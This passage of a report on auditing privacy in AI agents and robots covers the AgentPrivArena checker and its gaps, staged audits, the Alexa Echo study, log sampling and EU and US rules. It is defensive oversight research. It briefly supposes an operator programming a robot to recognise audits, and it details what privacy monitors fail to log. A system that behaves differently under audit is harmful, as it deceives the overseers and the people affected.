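*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark whose checker, AgentPrivAudit, comes closer to contextual integrity. Agents carry out 389 tasks with working email, chat and calendar software, filled with records about invented people. After an agent reads something, AgentPrivAudit uses a language model to list the possible flows with all five parameters. Before the agent sends anything, the model compares the message with that list, then lets it through, makes it vaguer or blocks it.

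Wang and Zhang tried the checker with three standards. The figures are averages for five agents.

| Protection | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| An instruction to respect privacy | 43.0% |
| Checker that looks for other people's identifying details | 26.5% |
| Checker that applies data minimisation | 19.7% |
| Checker that applies contextual integrity | 17.8% |

The agents remained almost as helpful with the checker as without it, scoring 2.59 instead of 2.60 out of 3 under contextual integrity. In a few tasks, though, the checker made a message so vague that it answered nothing.

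The standards had much less effect when the researchers simply told agents to follow one of the three. Leaks then averaged 40.7%. In a further experiment with two models, changing which model did the checking altered the leak rate by 6 to 10 percentage points, while changing which one acted as the agent made no significant difference. Operators may therefore prevent more leaks by spending on a better checker than on a better agent.

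The checker can judge only the facts it lists. With contextual integrity as the standard, the agents read 74.2% of the 1,175 facts they were supposed to protect, and the checker listed 70.5% of the facts they read. Its list therefore included 52.3% of the protected facts (74.2% × 70.5%) and omitted 47.7%. The agents had never read a little over half of the omitted facts. They had read the rest, about 22% of all the protected facts, but the checker did not list them. An auditor who used the list as a flow log could not distinguish these facts from the ones the agents never read.

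A majority vote of three language models determined whether a message leaked information, and no person has checked the results. The models agreed least often on the results under contextual integrity, so the 1.9-point gap between that standard and data minimisation is weak evidence of a difference between them.

### From mailboxes to cameras

Several features of these tools would suit a robot: describing each information flow by its parameters, keeping the checker separate from the agent, checking before anything leaves, and counting what the checker missed. The technical details transfer less well. AgentPrivAudit can read the recipient from a field in the email software, but a robot's speech has no such field. AudAgent looks for names, numbers and addresses in text, but a silent video of a woman hesitating over a pregnancy test contains none.

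Checking outgoing messages also does not address the first few stages of recording. AudAgent assumes that the agent's control program runs on the user's own device, but the operator controls a shop robot's program, and the woman in the aisle has no device that could monitor it.

Reading an agent's files may be easier to transfer, at least for add-ons. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues flagged at least one possible violation in 307 of the 563 add-ons without running any of them. One add-on was described as a way to "talk to" Apple health data, but its instructions sent health questions to a company that the description didn't mention. An auditor could read a household robot's add-ons in the same way. But much of what a robot does comes from a trained model, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its files.

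Their verdicts matched those of human annotators 83.2% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance, was only 0.35. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 74% of the time. An auditor should therefore treat such flags as cases to investigate rather than as findings.

### Auditing without the operator's help

Network measurement works best for devices that an auditor can buy. The auditor connects a home camera to a router they control, then records when it sends data, how much and to which addresses. Encryption usually hides the content, but timing can still be revealing. If someone walks past a camera in "privacy mode" 50 times and it sends a burst of data each time, but sends none when the room is empty, it is probably reporting the person's presence. The method can't show where the data goes after it reaches the first server.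 It is also hard to use on a delivery robot with a mobile connection, or in a shop that runs its own network.

Under the GDPR, people whom an agent has recorded are entitled to a copy of their personal data from its operator. They are also entitled to know why the operator uses the data, who receives it and how long the operator expects to keep it. The operator normally has a month to reply and can take two more months for complex requests. Twenty volunteers could note when they visited a shop, send in requests and compare the replies with the sign at the door. If the sign promises that video is deleted after a day, a clip from three weeks ago would show that the shop had kept it longer.

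This method may require volunteers to give the shop new information about themselves, such as a photograph so that it can find them in its video. If the shop replies that it holds nothing, it may not have searched thoroughly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, which could give operators grounds to resist coordinated requests.

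Staged visits test what an agent does in front of people. In the pharmacy, one volunteer could handle a pregnancy test and leave. A second would then ask the robot about her, and later about a third volunteer who had never been in. If the robot answers the two questions differently, it is disclosing something. Using volunteers puts no real customer's secret at risk. The auditors should come unannounced and vary their script, since an operator could programme a robot to recognise an audit, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise emissions tests. Staged visits can't show what the agent stores or infers.

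### An audit of Amazon's Echo

Umar Iqbal and colleagues combined several of these methods in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), an audit of Amazon's smart speakers. They invented users, each with an interest such as fashion or health. For each user, they installed and talked to add-ons on that topic, then compared the results with those for users with no such history. They recorded the speakers' network traffic, asked Amazon for the data it held on the invented users, and tracked how much advertisers bid to show those users ads on websites.

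Amazon and other companies, including advertising and tracking services, collected data about the conversations. Amazon inferred users' interests and used those interests to target ads. Some advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for users with a history of talking to the speaker as for those without one. The researchers found that Amazon and the add-ons' developers often didn't disclose these practices clearly. Amazon disputed many of the conclusions when a draft appeared in 2022, though it acknowledged that what people ask Alexa to buy or play can influence the ads they see.

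The audit is a good model because the researchers didn't need to see inside Amazon. They changed only what the user said to the speaker and looked for differences elsewhere. This can uncover an inference that no log entry would have shown. It can't establish the exact route the information took, and it covered only people who own a speaker, not dinner guests, who have no account whose ads would change.

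### What a clean sample leaves open

An auditor who has a flow log will usually have to sample it. Suppose a shop's agents produce 10,000 flows a day, and the auditor examines 300 of them at random and finds no violations. If 1% of all flows were violations, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 100 violations a day. To lower that limit to 10 a day, the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 flows with no violations.

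The limit applies only to flows in the log. Suppose the log is missing 3,000 of the 10,000 daily flows, roughly the share of facts that AgentPrivArena's checker overlooked. Even with a clean sample, there could then be up to 70 violations a day among the 7,000 logged flows, and the sample sets no limit for the 3,000 missing ones.

| Violations among the 3,000 unlogged flows | Daily violations the sample still allows |
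|---|---|
| 1%, the same as the limit for logged flows | 100 |
| 10% | 370 |
| All of them | 3,070 |

The last row is implausible, but the first is probably too optimistic. Unlogged flows include those an employee would rather hide and those the software failed to understand, so there is little reason to expect them to be as harmless as logged ones. Finding the missing entries may be a better use of an auditor's time than enlarging the sample.

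The auditor can also miss violations, and if they recognise only half of those they examine, the limit doubles to about 2%. The calculation assumes that the 300 flows are independent, but 300 pictures from one camera on a quiet morning are closer to a single observation.

A random sample is particularly likely to miss rare flows. If 20 of the 10,000 flows go to the police, there is a more than even chance that the sample will miss them all. The auditor should read all 20, because they may well matter most and there are so few of them.

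### When the log is itself surveillance

A log detailed enough to detect misbehavior by the pharmacy's robot could contain the entry "customer 4471, pregnancy tests, two minutes, 14:02". The pharmacy should not keep that record, even for auditing. Chatbot logs pose a similar problem. GovTech's *Identifying Privacy Risks*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, warns that applications which log conversations indiscriminately build up large stores of personal information that staff could misuse or a breach could expose.

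The most useful answer is to log the parameters without the content, since roles are usually enough to check a norm. For the man's question, the log needs only "robot; unidentified customer asked; about another customer; visit details; no permission; refused". It doesn't need his face, her name or the shelf.

If the log holds only each flow's parameters, the auditor has to trust the agent's labels. A picture logged as "shelf, no people" may have a customer in it. The operator could have the agent keep the full content of a small random sample, say 3% of flows, which would give the auditor 300 a day in the shop above. The agent has to choose the sample as the flows happen, so that the operator can't pick flattering ones afterwards. Some customers' pictures will stay on file for a few days as a result, which is a real loss of privacy, though a much smaller one than if the agent kept everyone's.

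Deleting logs quickly limits the damage from a breach but also destroys evidence. Someone who discovers in June that a robot gossiped about her in January will want the January log. An operator can compromise by deleting the sampled content within a week or so, keeping the parameters for some months, and then keeping only totals.

Who can open the log also matters, because managers at the operator could use it to time their staff. An outside body could hold the key, and each opening should itself be logged, because an auditor is also a recipient of the information. To reveal tampering, each entry can include a code computed from the previous entry, so that if someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. This works only if an outsider holds a recent code, and it can't detect events that the agent never logged.

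These measures work less well in a home. If the house has one teenager, the entry "parent asked about teenager; refused" identifies everyone involved, and anyone who reads it learns that there was something to ask about. When the robot goes into a bathroom, the log should probably record only that it entered with its camera off and left. An auditor could then check little else from the log and would have to rely on staged tests in an empty bathroom.

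### Who has to assess or audit

In the EU, the GDPR requires organisations to assess risks before they process personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. It specifically mentions large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public, which covers many shop and street cameras and probably fleets of delivery robots. The organisation carries out this impact assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it. Data protection authorities can audit the processing afterwards, as regulators elsewhere did with facial recognition in shops. As with smart glasses, the exemption for purely personal use covers a household but not the manufacturer.

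The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Such systems include remote biometric identification, such as a camera that checks faces against a watchlist, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. A camera that only counts stock is unlikely to qualify. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can demand logs from the system's provider, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Organisations that run biometric identification on recorded footage must report on its use every year.

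The Act passed in 2024 also requires remote biometric identification systems to be able to log when they were in use, which database they searched, the input behind each match and who verified the result. An auditor could use these entries to investigate mistaken matches. They don't cover who received an alert or what that person did next, so they are much less complete than a flow log.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Duties that already applied, including the bans on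 certain practices, still apply.

Household robots may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. A product's AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that AI intended solely for functions such as convenience or user assistance isn't one. The regulation also moves machinery out of the full high-risk regime. According to the explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead. The explainer lists the provider's duties on logs among the requirements that will move, but not the article with the six-month rule for organisations that use the system. These changes concern safety and product law, so the GDPR still applies to a robot vacuum's maker.

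The United States has no general equivalent, but some cities have surveillance ordinances. Oakland's, from 2018, requires city departments to produce an impact report and a use policy before they acquire surveillance technology, and to report on its use every year. San Francisco passed a similar law in 2019, though in March 2024 its voters let the police try new technology for up to a year before seeking approval of a policy. Seattle's comes closest to requiring an audit, because the city auditor reviews departments' use of the technology each year and an inspector general reviews police use. These laws apply to city departments, not supermarkets or robot companies, but they can affect the use of private cameras indirectly. San Francisco's, for example, covers agreements under which a department obtains information from someone else's surveillance technology.

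Companies may eventually have a common list of risks to test for. On 1 October 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its AI benchmarks, published a first draft that sorts agents' privacy risks into 25 types in five domains and sets out a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*). The draft is open for comments and nobody enforces it. MLCommons aims to have tests based on it in 2027. A shared way of tracing incidents would help auditors, who can now hardly compare different operators' failures.

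The draft covers agents that read email, make bookings and communicate with other software. Its goal is that an agent uses only the data needed for what its user intended. That goal would fail in the pharmacy, as would checking the agent's actions against the user's request, because the user is the man. A version for embedded agents would have to start from the people the agent senses, most of whom are not its users.
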